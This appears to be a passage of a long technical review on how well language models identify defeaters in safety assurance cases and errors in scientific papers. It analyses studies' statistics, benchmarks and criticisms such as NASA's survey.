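| Reasonableness (lower is better) | 4.72 | 2.94 | 4.00 | 3.89 |

Shahandashti and colleagues call these results "relatively moderate". On average, the assessors found the defeaters moderately reasonable in the best experiment and close to unreasonable in the worst. Their agreement was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.54. Khakzad Shahandashti's master's thesis covers the same nine fragments and measures, and its abstract credits the model with "effective proficiency" at identifying defeaters, but the paper's description fits the numbers better.

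The example greatly changed the reasonableness ratings when the prompt had no background, but hardly changed the fuzzy and cosine scores. It may have helped mainly by showing what an acceptable answer looks like, since it was about a light bulb and can't have given the model any information about particle accelerators.

The background didn't clearly help. It lowered the fuzzy and cosine scores and raised BLEU slightly. It improved the reasonableness rating without the example but worsened it with the example. This is mildly discouraging for Gohar and Lutz's proposal to supply more knowledge, although the model received only a few paragraphs of background, not design documents. The team reports no statistical tests, and with 20 reference defeaters, some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

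### Why the similarity scores say little about defeaters found

The automatic scores measure how similar two texts are, so a cosine similarity of 0.64 doesn't mean that the model found 64% of the defeaters. Doubts with similar wording can differ in substance. "Unless the battery monitor is out of calibration" and "Unless the battery monitor is out of range" differ by one word but call for different repairs. "Unless the charge reading is wrong" shares little wording with the first, but a human coder would probably accept it as at least a partial match.

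The reference defeaters also have problems. One claim is that a signal will arrive in less than 100 microseconds, and one of its reference defeaters is that the signal takes 100 microseconds or more. This only negates the claim, so a model could match it without identifying anything that might delay the signal. Another fragment has two reference defeaters with identical wording.

Some references also break the rules in the prompt. Under those rules, an undermining defeater begins with "But" and questions the data, yet the two references that the team labels as undermining both begin with "Unless" and describe magnets that fail to activate. A model that followed the instructions would lose points for not matching these references.

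These problems make it impossible to compare the two teams' models. The older GPT-3.5 scored well on the CERN case and the newer GPT-4 Turbo scored only moderately on parts of the same case, but the difference probably reflects the tests more than the models. Gohar and Lutz asked for a plain list and matched it by meaning, while the York team required a formal notation and relied largely on text similarity.

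### NASA's survey

In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA's Langley Research Center looked for evidence to support using language models for certification. They found 14 works on language models and safety arguments, six of which proposed generating defeaters. Only eight of the 14 described a study of how well the models performed. Graydon and Lehman conclude that none of these studies showed that the models are effective for this work.

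In four works, researchers quizzed a model about notation, as the York team did in its first stage. Graydon and Lehman object that the answers are in online manuals, and that knowing how to draw an argument is different from knowing whether a system is safe. The York results support their objection, because the model that earned an A on the quiz produced defeaters that were at best moderately reasonable when the team gave it real arguments.

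Six works, including both tests on known defeaters, checked whether a model could reproduce something people had already written. Graydon and Lehman raise several objections to these tests, and they don't all apply equally to the two teams.

### Had the models already seen the answers?

A model may reproduce a known defeater because it found the flaw or because the defeater was in its training data. Graydon and Lehman point out that the examples came from papers published before the models' training cutoff.

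GPT-4 Turbo may have seen the defeaters in the York tests during training, which is a serious problem for those tests. Shahandashti and colleagues acknowledge this, since both source papers appeared in 2023 and the model's training data extends into that year. They argue that the model had not seen most of the fragments in their converted format, but that is weak protection because the conversion changes only the labels and layout, not the doubts. Still, a model that had memorised the defeaters word for word should have scored far above 0.48 on BLEU, so copying probably didn't help much.

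The objection that the model may have remembered the answers is weaker against Gohar and Lutz. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data, about two years before the CERN argument appeared. The team had only recently written the drone fragment, and nobody had published it. GPT-3.5 missed at most two of the fragment's 20 defeaters, so it did about as well as on the CERN case. Twenty is a small number, but if the model had relied on memory for the CERN case, it should have done noticeably worse on the drone fragment.

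GPT-3.5's training data probably included a great deal about accelerators and drones in general. Human experts have the same advantage, and it doesn't invalidate the test.

### Small examples and whole safety cases

Graydon and Lehman also object that the examples were small and academic, and left out much of what real aviation certification requires. "Small" is a fair description of the drone fragment, which has six claims, but not of the CERN case, which concerns a real machine and has 509 elements by the York team's count.

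However, neither team had a model search the whole CERN case. Gohar and Lutz supplied single claims, and the York team supplied fragments with one to four reference defeaters each. Some flaws can be found only by comparing distant parts of an argument. For example, Barrett and colleagues found that the top claim in Google DeepMind's safety case was broader than the argument beneath it. A model that receives one claim at a time can't find that flaw. Gohar and Lutz want future tests to cover combinations of claims and whether the evidence rebuts a defeater.

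Graydon and Lehman ask whether the examples in general were worth reproducing. The question is reasonable because one of the recorded defeaters merely negates its claim.

### Defeaters or failure conditions?

Graydon and Lehman observe that published defeaters are sometimes just conditions in which the system fails, such as a loss of power. Engineers already look for such conditions in safety analysis, using methods like failure modes and effects analysis. So it is unclear whether a search for defeaters adds to that analysis, replaces it or repeats it.

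All 20 defeaters in the York reference set describe something going wrong in the equipment or its operation, such as a damaged cable, a failed power supply or a late signal. None is a doubt about a test result or a step in the reasoning, not even the four that the team labels as undermining or undercutting. The five new drone defeaters are also things that could go wrong during a flight. Gohar and Lutz's material is a little more varied, because it includes doubts about whether a battery monitor is calibrated and whether a controller monitors the right signal, though GPT-3.5 missed the second.

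A failure condition can still be a defeater. If a power failure would make a claim false, it rebuts the claim, whichever method revealed it. The objection is about what the tests measure. They provide some evidence that a model can suggest ways for equipment to fail, but almost none about whether it can spot the kind of faulty reasoning that Greenwell and colleagues' readers found. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) cites the appendix of NASA's full report for the related point that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

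A better test would start from a finished safety analysis and count only the valid defeaters the analysis had missed. Otherwise, a model could score well by rediscovering hazards the engineers had already dealt with.

### The missing human comparison

Neither team asked people to do the same task. Graydon and Lehman argue that a model should be at least as effective as the relevant alternatives, which include more than an unaided person. If a model works by learning common patterns of defeater, someone could give reviewers those patterns as a checklist.

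This comparison would be fair, but nobody appears to have tested such a checklist on safety cases, and the general checklists in the software inspection experiments didn't help. Unlike a model, a checklist can't adapt its suggestions to a new claim, but it is much easier to audit.

The comparison should also include the person who checks the model's output. Gohar and Lutz intend their method to assist analysts, but tested the model without an analyst. Graydon and Lehman stress that supervising a model is a different task from writing or reviewing an argument, and that nobody knows how well people do it. A reviewer who receives 30 plausible doubts might find more real flaws than one who starts from nothing, but might also spend their time rejecting bad suggestions and never think about what the list omits. Neither team measured how long checking would take, so the tests can't settle whether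 models save money either.

Graydon and Lehman also complain more generally that language models produce text without regard for whether it is true, which is how the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit. This matters more when a model supplies evidence than when it suggests defeaters, because invented evidence that nobody notices puts a falsehood in the safety case, while an invented defeater leads someone to investigate a problem that doesn't exist. The main danger in a search for defeaters is that a team will treat a long list from a model as proof that the search was thorough.

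### Replies to the criticism

Searches found no published reply from either team. Others have replied, but without new measurements. Kirilenko (2025) wrote *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development* for Parasoft, a company that sells software testing tools. He agrees that a qualified person must build and approve the final argument, but thinks that models can usefully flag possible defeaters and that the time savings are "very real". He gives no figures from a search for defeaters, and his company has a commercial interest in the answer.

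The title of Bloomfield's (2025) talk, *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, raises a more interesting challenge. If people do the work badly, it is unreasonable to demand perfection from a model. Bloomfield expects that engineers, who must now justify using AI, will in future have to justify not using it. Graydon and Lehman anticipate part of this argument, accepting that people make mistakes but denying that this alone makes automation an improvement. A press column reposted by Digitpatrox quotes the full NASA report as comparing the decision to automate with the release of a dangerous product, which also requires a safety analysis first.

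Based on these two tests, NASA's position is the more defensible one whenever a model replaces a reviewer. It is less persuasive when a team finishes its own review and then runs a model for extra suggestions. The bird attack shows that such a search can find something useful, and the main drawback is the time spent on worthless suggestions.

### No reruns with newer models

Searches found no repeat of either test with a model from 2025 or 2026, and no new benchmark of recorded defeaters, so the published scores are only for older models. Newer models may well have higher recall, because they know more and can process far more of a safety case at once. It is unknown whether they would also question the assumptions behind a claim or propose fewer worthless defeaters.

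Rohlinger and colleagues recently trained programs to imitate two experts' ratings of 171 defeaters, which a model had generated for a study published in 2024. Their method could make it cheaper to score a new model's output.

Repeating the old tests would no longer be informative, because a current model may have trained on the test material. The CERN argument has been public since 2023, and Gohar and Lutz released the drone fragment with its reference defeaters. Contamination was a weak objection to the original GPT-3.5 result, but it would be a strong objection to a rerun. Shahandashti and colleagues plan to use more recent cases that are not public. Such cases are hard to obtain because companies treat them as sensitive, but a developer could run the test on its own cases and publish only the scores.

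## Language-model defeaters judged by practitioners

A test against recorded defeaters gives a model no credit for a good new doubt. Evaluators can also show the model's suggestions to people who develop safety cases and ask which ones they would keep. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Critical Systems Labs, a Canadian company that assesses safety-critical systems, have done this in two evaluations of a method called AI-supported eliminative argumentation (AI-EA).

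### How the method works

In 2023, *Supporting Assurance Case Development Using Generative AI* proposed using language models to generate defeaters, because eliminative argumentation doesn't guarantee that engineers will think of every relevant doubt. In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2024), Viger, Murphy and colleagues built and tested a working version with OpenAI's GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

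The method has four steps:

1. The model receives a fragment of the safety case. The team tried three kinds of prompt, which Rohlinger and colleagues describe as using background information, generic doubts, and challenges specific to the context.
2. The model writes each defeater in three parts: what is wrong, where in the argument the problem lies, and why it is a problem.
3. An engineer treats each defeater as a question about the argument and decides whether it belongs in the case.
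4. If it does, the engineer either adds an argument that removes the doubt or leaves it in the case as a residual risk.

The defeaters GPT-4 generated refer to parent claims, child claims and other elements by label, so the model was evidently given the structure of each argument fragment. Gohar and Lutz instead gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time.

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) describes how a defeater was answered in the safety case for CERN's Machine Protection System. One claim in the case is that a large graphite block will safely absorb beams removed from the accelerator. The people who wrote the case attached the defeater that a beam of high energy density might heat the block beyond its safe temperature. They answered that the block can take the heat of a beam and has time to cool before the next one. Their evidence includes a protocol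 that stops an experiment from starting while the block may be too hot.

The three-part form is meant to exclude doubts that nobody can act on. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), a talk about the same project, gives the example that some unconsidered factor might undermine one of the claims, which is true of almost any safety case. A more useful defeater is that a cruise control case doesn't consider incorrect sensor inputs, which would cast doubt on a particular claim about the test objectives. An engineer who reads this knows which claim to check and what to look for.

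### What GPT-4 produced for two safety cases

In the first evaluation, GPT-4 generated 171 defeaters for nine fragments of two safety cases. One was the CERN case, and the other was a 317-element case for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle in front.

Reviewers worked with experts on the systems to score each part of each defeater. A part scored 0 if it was missing or did not follow the required form, 1 if it was generic, and 2 if it was specific and reasonable. The table paraphrases one defeater from each case, with the scores in brackets.

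| Part | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What | It is uncertain how well the radar and machine learning keep a safe distance (1) | The case relies totally on the beam loss monitors to detect dangerous losses (2) |
| Where | Reliance on a system whose inner workings nobody has analysed (0) | Child claim 9 (2) |
| Why | Engineers may be unable to predict or prevent failures of a system they don't understand (2) | The monitors might be faulty and give no timely warning (1) |

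Viger and colleagues report the following overall results. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Result | Share of defeaters | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete in all three parts | 52% | 89 |
| Beyond repair, such as irrelevant or incoherent | 5% | 9 |
| Confirmed by the case's developers as a reasonable doubt or an error in the argument | 25% | 43 |

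GPT-4 rarely produced nonsense, but it produced many well-formed defeaters that the developers didn't accept. Of all the defeaters, 89 were concrete in all three parts, and the developers confirmed only 43 overall, so at least 46 concrete ones went unconfirmed. Viger therefore treats informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful defeater.

The CERN example shows that a specific doubt can still be questionable. Besides the beam loss monitors, the accelerator has an interlock that is connected to every system that could cause damage and triggers a beam dump if any of them enters an unsafe state. "Total reliance" on the monitors might be a fair criticism of the fragment GPT-4 was given, but it describes the accelerator poorly. The reviewers nevertheless gave that part of the defeater a 2.

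### How much the developers' verdict tells us

At an acceptance rate of 25%, developers read about four suggestions for each defeater they confirm. If each suggestion took five minutes to assess (an assumed figure), reading all 171 would take about 14 hours, or 20 minutes per confirmed defeater. This would add little to the roughly 92 days of work it took to build the CERN case.

Whether it is a good use of time depends on what the confirmed defeaters were. Graydon and Lehman ask how much value identifying defeaters adds and at what cost, and an acceptance rate is only part of the answer. An overlooked way the accelerator could be damaged and a missing sentence in the argument could each count as one confirmed defeater.

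The judges also weren't independent, because some of the people who built the CERN case co-authored the AI-EA evaluation. Developers may be reluctant to admit flaws in their argument, which would lower the acceptance rate, while researchers may want their method to succeed, which would raise it. We can't tell which tendency was stronger. Critical Systems Labs has since added the method to Socrates, its software for writing safety cases, so it has a commercial interest too.

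People appear to have been far better than GPT-4 at finding defeaters for the same machine. While writing the CERN case, the team raised defeaters that were missing from their source documents. Viger and colleagues report that engineers at CERN confirmed all of these defeaters and added only a handful of their own.

However, comparing this 100% with GPT-4's 25% is biased against GPT-4. The authors could leave out any doubt they thought was weak before CERN saw the list, whereas the evaluation counted everything GPT-4 produced. The judges also differed, with CERN's engineers assessing the authors' doubts and the developers of the safety case assessing GPT-4's. A fairer test would mix the two sets of defeaters, reword them in a common style, and ask CERN's engineers to judge them without knowing their source.

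### Two reviewers who disagreed about reasons

The finding that 52% of the defeaters were concrete depends on the reviewers' scores. Viger mentions three reviewers, but Rohlinger and colleagues analyse scores from two, who often disagreed. The table gives their agreement (Cohen's kappa) on each part of the defeaters. Rohlinger and colleagues' counts for the two cases add up to 172, one more than the published total.

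| Part | Cruise control, 75 defeaters | CERN, 97 defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why | −0.02 | 0.15 |

The "why" part of the cruise control defeaters has the lowest value. Both reviewers gave a single score of 0. One gave 19 scores of 1 and 55 of 2, and the other gave 24 of 1 and 50 of 2. They gave the same score to 42 of the 75 defeaters.

- Observed agreement: p_o = 42/75 = 0.56.
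- Agreement expected by chance: p_e = (1 × 1 + 19 × 24 + 55 × 50) / 75² ≈ 0.57.
- Kappa: κ = (0.56 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57) ≈ −0.02.

Two people who handed out these scores at random would agree on about 43 defeaters, one more than the reviewers did.

The skewed scores contribute to this result. Both reviewers gave most defeaters a 2, so they would often have agreed on a 2 by chance. If each had used the three scores equally often, chance agreement would have been only 0.33, and the same 42 agreements would have given a kappa of 0.34.

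But the skew doesn't fully explain the low kappa. If each reviewer had given each score just as often, but not necessarily to the same defeaters, they could have agreed on as many as 70 defeaters, for a kappa of 0.84. One reviewer scored 20 reasons below 2 and the other scored 25 below 2, but they both marked down only six or seven of the same defeaters, and random marking would produce an overlap of about seven. The reviewers evidently had different ideas of what makes a reason too generic.

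Other reviewers might therefore have produced a figure well above or below 52%. The developers' confirmation was a separate judgement, so the low kappas don't directly weaken the 25% figure. But experts who disagree on whether a reason is specific may also disagree on whether a doubt is reasonable.

### A program that scores defeaters

Rohlinger and colleagues see this disagreement as a reason to automate the scoring. Their program works as follows:

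1. BERT, an older language model, turns the text of each defeater into a list of 768 numbers that represent its meaning.
2. A classifier learns to predict the scores for "what" and "why" from these numbers. Its training examples are 32 cruise control defeaters and 42 CERN defeaters, nearly all of which the two reviewers had scored identically on both parts. The researchers added artificial examples of the rarer scores.
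3. Another classifier adjusts the predictions using the defeater's place in the safety case. It considers, for instance, whether the defeater refers to an actual element of the case and how similar the two texts are.

For "where", the program simply searches for a reference to a labelled element.

The researchers then tested the program on 92 other defeaters, chosen mainly because the reviewers had disagreed about them. They calculate F1 for each possible score and report an average of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For a score of 2, precision is the share of the program's 2s that are correct, and recall is the share of the parts that should get a 2 that the program scores as 2.

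A prediction apparently counts as correct in the 0.84 figure if it matches either reviewer, even when the two disagree. According to the published distributions, neither reviewer gave a 0 for "what" or "why" in the test set. When they disagreed on either, one had given a 1 and the other a 2, so any prediction except 0 matched one of them. Compared with one reviewer at a time, the same program's F1 is between 0.43 and 0.69.

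The program with an F1 of 0.84 gave a 2 in 169 of its 184 predictions for "what" and "why", and a program that gave every part a 2 would do about as well. The simplest classifier that Rohlinger and colleagues tried very probably did give every part a 2, and its average F1 is 0.83. Its precision equals the square of its recall in every comparison, apart from rounding, as happens when a program always gives the same answer.

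Rohlinger and colleagues also report that the program improved agreement by about 40%. Their baseline is the kappa between the two reviewers on the test set. For "why", that kappa was −0.50 in the cruise control case and −0.40 in the CERN case. These values are low because the researchers selected defeaters on which the reviewers disagreed. The program's kappa with each reviewer on "why" ranged from −0.09 to 0.10, about what chance would produce.

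When two reviewers disagree, a program's agreement with either one can't establish quality, because it doesn't show which reviewer was right. A more informative test would hold back some defeaters on which the reviewers agreed and try the program on those. Even then, a good result would show only that the program can recognise a specific, well-formed doubt. To save developers work, its scores would also have to predict which defeaters they confirm. For example, if developers confirmed 60% of the high-scoring defeaters and 5% of the rest, they could read the high-scoring ones first. Viger's team has released its defeaters and assessments, so other researchers may be able to try this without collecting new data.

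### Eight practitioners and their own safety cases

In the second evaluation, eight practitioners used AI-EA to help develop safety cases. According to Viger, they found its suggestions clear, concise and easy to review, and added about 32% of them to their cases. People alone identified about 23% of the defeaters, and the model alone about 30%.

These results are more encouraging than the 25% acceptance rate from the first evaluation, but the two rates measure different things. The practitioners were still working on their cases, and an unfinished argument has more gaps. Adding a doubt to a draft also concedes less than admitting an error in a finished case.

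Viger's summary gives no totals for any of these percentages, and searches did not find the study's full publication. The most natural reading is that 23% and 30% are shares of all the defeaters found, so that both the practitioners and the model found the other 47%. The practitioners would then have found 70% of the total, and the model would have added 43% to their list. If the 30% is instead a share of the model's suggestions, the size of the overlap is unknown. The shares may also include suggestions that the practitioners rejected, in which case a model could raise its unique contribution just by producing more bad ones.

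With only eight people, one or two who accepted many suggestions could also have had a large effect on the averages.

The summary doesn't mention anyone who worked without the model. The practitioners found the suggestions especially useful as a sanity check after a first pass, so some of them may have searched on their own before looking at the model's list. If so, comparing the two passes would show what they found after seeing the list. But most people notice something new when they reread their own work, so part of the gain may have come from taking a second look. To separate the two effects, another group would have to make a second pass of the same length without the model.

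### Does a bad suggestion cost only time?

Viger argues that a language model's mistakes are relatively harmless when it only suggests defeaters. In one of the talk's examples, an engineer asks a model whether a car's automated braking is safe at night. The model's answer is that infrared sensors make it safe, but the car has none. An engineer who believed this would be falsely confident. If the model had instead suggested that the infrared sensors might fail in fog, the engineer would look for the sensors, find none, and discard the doubt. In Viger's view, such false doubts lead to too much caution but do not make a system less safe.

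This is a good argument about a single false doubt that a competent engineer investigates. It is less convincing about a whole review, because rejecting bad suggestions leaves less time for checking the evidence. Google DeepMind's outside reviewers found some of their most convincing flaws by checking the evidence. If AI-EA's suggestions really take only a few minutes each, the lost time is small for a large case, but it could matter in a short review.

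A language model can also generate many false doubts that are easy to remove, and removing them inflates the measure of confidence used in eliminative argumentation.

A more serious concern is that reading a model's list may change which doubts reviewers come up with on their own. After working through 30 plausible doubts, they may feel that the search is finished. They may also keep thinking along the same lines. If most suggestions concern equipment failures, as in the earlier tests on known defeaters, reviewers may think of more equipment failures and pay less attention to faulty reasoning. Viger's argument doesn't cover this risk, because it concerns false doubts in the model's list, not real ones missing from it.

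An invented example shows how large the effect would have to be to outweigh the model's help. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 12 valid defeaters, and a model finds ten, six of which are the same. If the engineer searches as hard as they would alone, the model adds four defeaters, for a total of 16. Six of the engineer's 12 are not on the model's list. If seeing the list first causes the engineer to miss five of those six, the total drops to 11, one fewer than the engineer would find without the model. The loss could matter even if the total rose, because the defeaters the engineer missed might be the serious ones.

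The user study provides little evidence on whether the model's suggestions displace practitioners' own ideas. The practitioners found about 23% of the defeaters without the model's help, so the suggestions did not stop them from contributing their own. But we cannot know how many more they would have found without the suggestions. If they completed a first pass before seeing the model's list, the 23% figure is not evidence about displacement at all.

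Searches found no experiment that tests this effect on people reviewing safety cases. In a fairly simple one, researchers could generate a list of suggestions in advance and divide reviewers of similar experience into three groups with equal time. One group would never see the list, another would see it halfway through, and the third would have it from the start. Judges who didn't know which group had found each defeater would assess them all, and researchers would then count the valid defeaters from each group that were not on the list. If the group that had the list from the start found fewer of these than the group that never saw it, either the suggestions or the time spent reading them displaced the reviewers' own search. Results from the group that saw the list halfway through would show how much of this loss can be avoided by introducing it later.

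In the meantime, teams can reduce the risk by writing down their own doubts before they run a model. That way they keep whatever they found themselves, though they may search less carefully if they expect the model to find what they miss.

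## Tests with planted or previously confirmed flaws

The evaluations of AI-EA counted the suggestions that people accepted, but not the flaws that both they and the model missed. Researchers can count misses by planting flaws in a text, or by using a text whose authors have already admitted errors in it. Searches found no test of either kind on safety cases, with human reviewers or with language models. In 2006, Greenwell and colleagues announced a trial of the fallacy taxonomy that would have come close. One study of language models as reviewers used safety cases that happened to contain a few known defects, but most of the evidence comes from tests on scientific papers.

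### Planting a flaw

To test reviewers on the drone battery argument from the first section, a researcher could take a version that experts have already checked and make three changes:

- Lengthen the planned route until it takes more energy than a full battery holds. This creates a rebutting defeater.
- Change the calibration record so that the battery monitor's last calibration came before a repair. This creates an undermining defeater.
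- State that the 90% rule comes from flights in still air, and forecast a strong headwind. This creates an undercutting defeater.

Half of the reviewers would get the altered version and half the original. The altered version measures recall, and the original checks for false alarms. If reviewers object to the 90% rule equally often in both versions, their objections are not evidence that they noticed the change.

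False alarms are harder to count than misses because the original argument probably has flaws of its own. An objection to something the researcher didn't plant may be correct, so a qualified person has to judge each one. Most of the tests below skip this step because it takes so much work. Without it, reviewers can improve their scores by objecting to more things.

Recall also depends on which flaws the researcher plants, and in what proportions. Suppose a technique finds 90% of ambiguous terms but 20% of missing hazards. Its recall is 55% in a test with equal numbers of each. If four-fifths of the flaws in real safety cases are missing hazards and the rest are ambiguous terms, its recall there is 34%. The test also gives no information about kinds of flaw the researcher didn't think of.

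Confirmed errors don't depend on the researcher's imagination, but they are limited to those that somebody found and could prove. Accident inquiries could supply confirmed errors in safety cases, as the Nimrod investigation did. However, current models have probably been trained on the published findings of well-known inquiries, and many safety engineers have read them.

### Language models as reviewers of safety cases

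In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues had four language models review safety and security cases written in GSN. They took their criteria from the first four stages of SCSC's review, the last of which is an attempt to defeat the argument. They turned each criterion into step-by-step instructions with a fixed notation for the answers. For each problem, the model had to give the label and text of the element concerned, describe the issue and suggest a repair. For the last criterion, it also had to list defeaters and the element each one attacks.

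The team collected five published cases with between 24 and 76 elements each. The cases covered a lane management system for cars, the part of Baidu's Apollo driving software that predicts trajectories, an infusion pump for pain relief, an instant messaging server, and a highly automated car. The models reviewed four cases, and the fifth served as a worked example in some prompts. Each model reviewed each case on each criterion with three prompts, which were a plain one, one with the step-by-step instructions, and one with both the instructions and the example. Five runs of every combination produced 960 reviews.

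The study has no planted flaws or reference reviews. Yu and colleagues explain that no public ground truth exists because of proprietary and security concerns. Two of them therefore rated a sample of the reviews and agreed on guidelines. One then rated all 960 reviews for informativeness, coherence and usefulness on a scale from 1 (best) to 5, so the scores reflect one person's judgement.

DeepSeek-R1 did best overall. Its average over the three measures was 1.95 with instructions and an example, and 2.92 with the plain prompt. But the overall averages overstate how well the models found defeaters. The table gives the scores for the last criterion, criticism and defeat, with the fullest prompt.

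| Model | Informativeness | Coherence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.10 | 2.15 | 3.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.20 | 2.30 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 1.30 | 2.70 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.20 | 2.35 | 3.55 |

All four models gave detailed criticisms, but the rater found the criticisms only moderately useful at best. The notation may explain some of the detail, since it requires a description and a repair for every issue. Similarly, in AI-EA's first evaluation, the developers left many well-formed defeaters unconfirmed.

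Some of the output was specific enough to act on. For example, the Apollo case cites the same operational test logs as evidence for two claims, and DeepSeek-R1's output included the doubt that the logs might not cover both design and operation. A reviewer could settle this by reading the logs.

The known defects were in the infusion pump and messaging cases. Several elements there share a label, which breaks a core rule of GSN, and some goals have no argument or evidence beneath them. The models consistently found at least half of the duplicate labels, but not always all. They missed some of the unsupported goals and sometimes struggled to find any. This is a poor result, because a short conventional program could find every defect of both kinds.

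The duplicate labels also led to a false alarm. Two goals in the pump case are labelled G3, one about delivering too much of the drug and the other about delivering too little. Gemini flagged both as unsupported, but only the first was.

Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to refine the models' reviews. The models referred to elements that were not in the case, missed real gaps and, with the plain prompt, often gave generic advice. They also criticised cases for omitting information that was in accompanying documents, partly because the researchers had not given the models those documents.

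The models also graded each case from 1 to 5, but their grades would not help anyone decide whether a case is ready. Agreement between the models was close to chance, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) ranging from −0.16 to 0.15, even though the average grades were all middling, between 2.5 and 3.75.

### Errors in scientific papers

Like a safety case, a scientific paper is a long document that uses evidence to argue for a claim. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of 83 papers with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of these errors, 59 led to a correction and 32 to a retraction. The most common kinds were faulty equations or proofs (37), duplicated figures (27) and inconsistent data (18). To get credit, a model had to give an error's location and a description that another model judged to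 match. In *CoDefeater*, people did the matching and also recorded partial matches.

OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Precision is the share of reported errors that are on the list, so o3 reported about 15 unlisted errors for every listed one. Son and colleagues count every unlisted error as a false alarm, and their case studies suggested that models very rarely find real errors outside the list. But an author who admits one mistake may have made others, so the true precision could be somewhat higher.

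Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 26 SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science, which contained 29 errors in equations or proofs. The model found 55.2% of the errors in one pass. Google's tool, which runs on the same model but divides each paper into segments and uses more computing time on the harder ones, found 89.7%.

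Jayaram and colleagues list these results beside o3's 21.1% but warn that their grader was less strict. They also used a subset on which o3 had done well. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors, so progress since 2025 is probably much smaller than the comparison suggests. The result for Google's tool also needs some caution, because its last step includes a web search for invented references that could turn up a retraction notice.

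In each of two tests, the best systems of mid-2026 found just over 70% of the planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted mathematical errors, false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experiments in papers from eight fields. In the table, a dash means the test scored recall only.

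| Texts | Flaws | Best single model or system | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOT: 83 papers in ten fields | 91 confirmed | o3 | 21.1% | 6.1% |
| SPOT subset: 26 papers | 29 confirmed | Google's Paper Assistant Tool | 89.7% | – |
| Ten psychology papers | 100 planted | GPT-5.5 | 71% | – |
| Papers in eight fields | Four types, planted | OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | – |

In the psychology test, recall depended heavily on the choice of flaws. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that the models immediately reached the top of the scale. Litvak then made the test harder by deleting text as well as altering it, for instance by removing the sentence that explained how a study calculated its main measure.

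Seven of the final 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about registering the study in advance and reporting every measure, and no system reported that they were missing. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what a complete paper should contain, because there is no false statement to object to. Reviewers face the same problem with a safety case that ignores a hazard.

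Automation makes it possible to plant far more errors. *FLAWS* (2025) contains 713 pairs, each made up of a paper and an error that Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 wrote to invalidate the paper's central claims. But a model presumably plants only flaws it can identify, so such a test may leave out those that models tend to miss.

### Dividing the document and pooling the models

OpenAIReview, the best system in Nguyen and colleagues' test, checks each passage of a paper against the neighbouring passages and a running summary of the definitions, assumptions and claims so far. It can therefore catch contradictions between distant parts of a long document. GPT-5.5 found 71.6% of the planted errors with this system and 59.8% when given the whole paper and a single prompt. The system raised recall for all six models tested, by 12 to 25 percentage points. Recall rose most for errors in prose, such as faulty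 reasoning, from 36.8% to 68.4%.

The same approach would be worth trying on a whole safety case, which the models in the earlier tests on known defeaters never received.

Pooling the output of several models also raised recall. Together, the six models in Nguyen and colleagues' test found 83.3% of the planted errors, and all the systems in the psychology test found 93%. However, pooling means someone has more comments to check. GPT-5.5 alone made 512 comments on the ten psychology papers, or about 51 per paper, of which around seven matched a planted error. The 11 systems in Litvak's published ranking made 3,641 comments, including duplicates, or 364 per paper.

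Nobody checked the unmatched comments. Some are probably right, because the papers had flaws of their own. Making more comments did not always increase recall. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 made 704 comments but found only 66 errors.

Feedback from users suggests that false alarms are a problem. Users of OpenAIReview's public version cast 1.44 favourable votes for every unfavourable one, but their most common complaints were about false positives and trivial points. When Google offered its tool to people submitting papers to a theoretical computer science conference, only 55.8% of the 124 survey respondents called the feedback mostly or entirely factual.

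*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports precision and recall for twelve models, scored against a rubric from human experts rather than planted flaws. GPT-5.4 had the highest precision, 93.8%, but raised only 26.6% of the points in the rubric. Claude Opus models raised 38% to 39%, with a precision of 71% to 76%. These precision figures seem to reflect the quality of each comment, so they are not comparable with SPOT's 6.1%. They still show that a model can keep false alarms low by saying little, though it would then score poorly on a test of recall alone.

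### Naming a fallacy and finding one

Researchers have also built benchmarks for recognising fallacies. In *Illuminating Logical Fallacies with the CAMPFIRE Corpus* (Blodgett, Bonial and colleagues, 2025), three annotators trained in linguistics looked for 25 kinds of fallacy in texts about Covid-19, the war in Ukraine and a train derailment in Ohio. The guidelines set out tests for each fallacy. For example, a slippery slope must present one event as indirectly causing a second, more extreme one.

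On three texts that every annotator labelled, kappa for each pair of annotators was between 0.69 and 0.86. These values are high partly because most clauses contain no fallacy and the annotators usually agreed about those. Excluding the clauses that both annotators considered sound lowers kappa to between 0.47 and 0.72.

Annotators agreed less on earlier datasets. Blodgett and colleagues cite one from 2021 in which kappa was 0.38 for hasty generalization, a fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues had left out of their taxonomy. *MAFALDA*, a benchmark from 2023, allows for such disagreement by accepting more than one label for the same passage.

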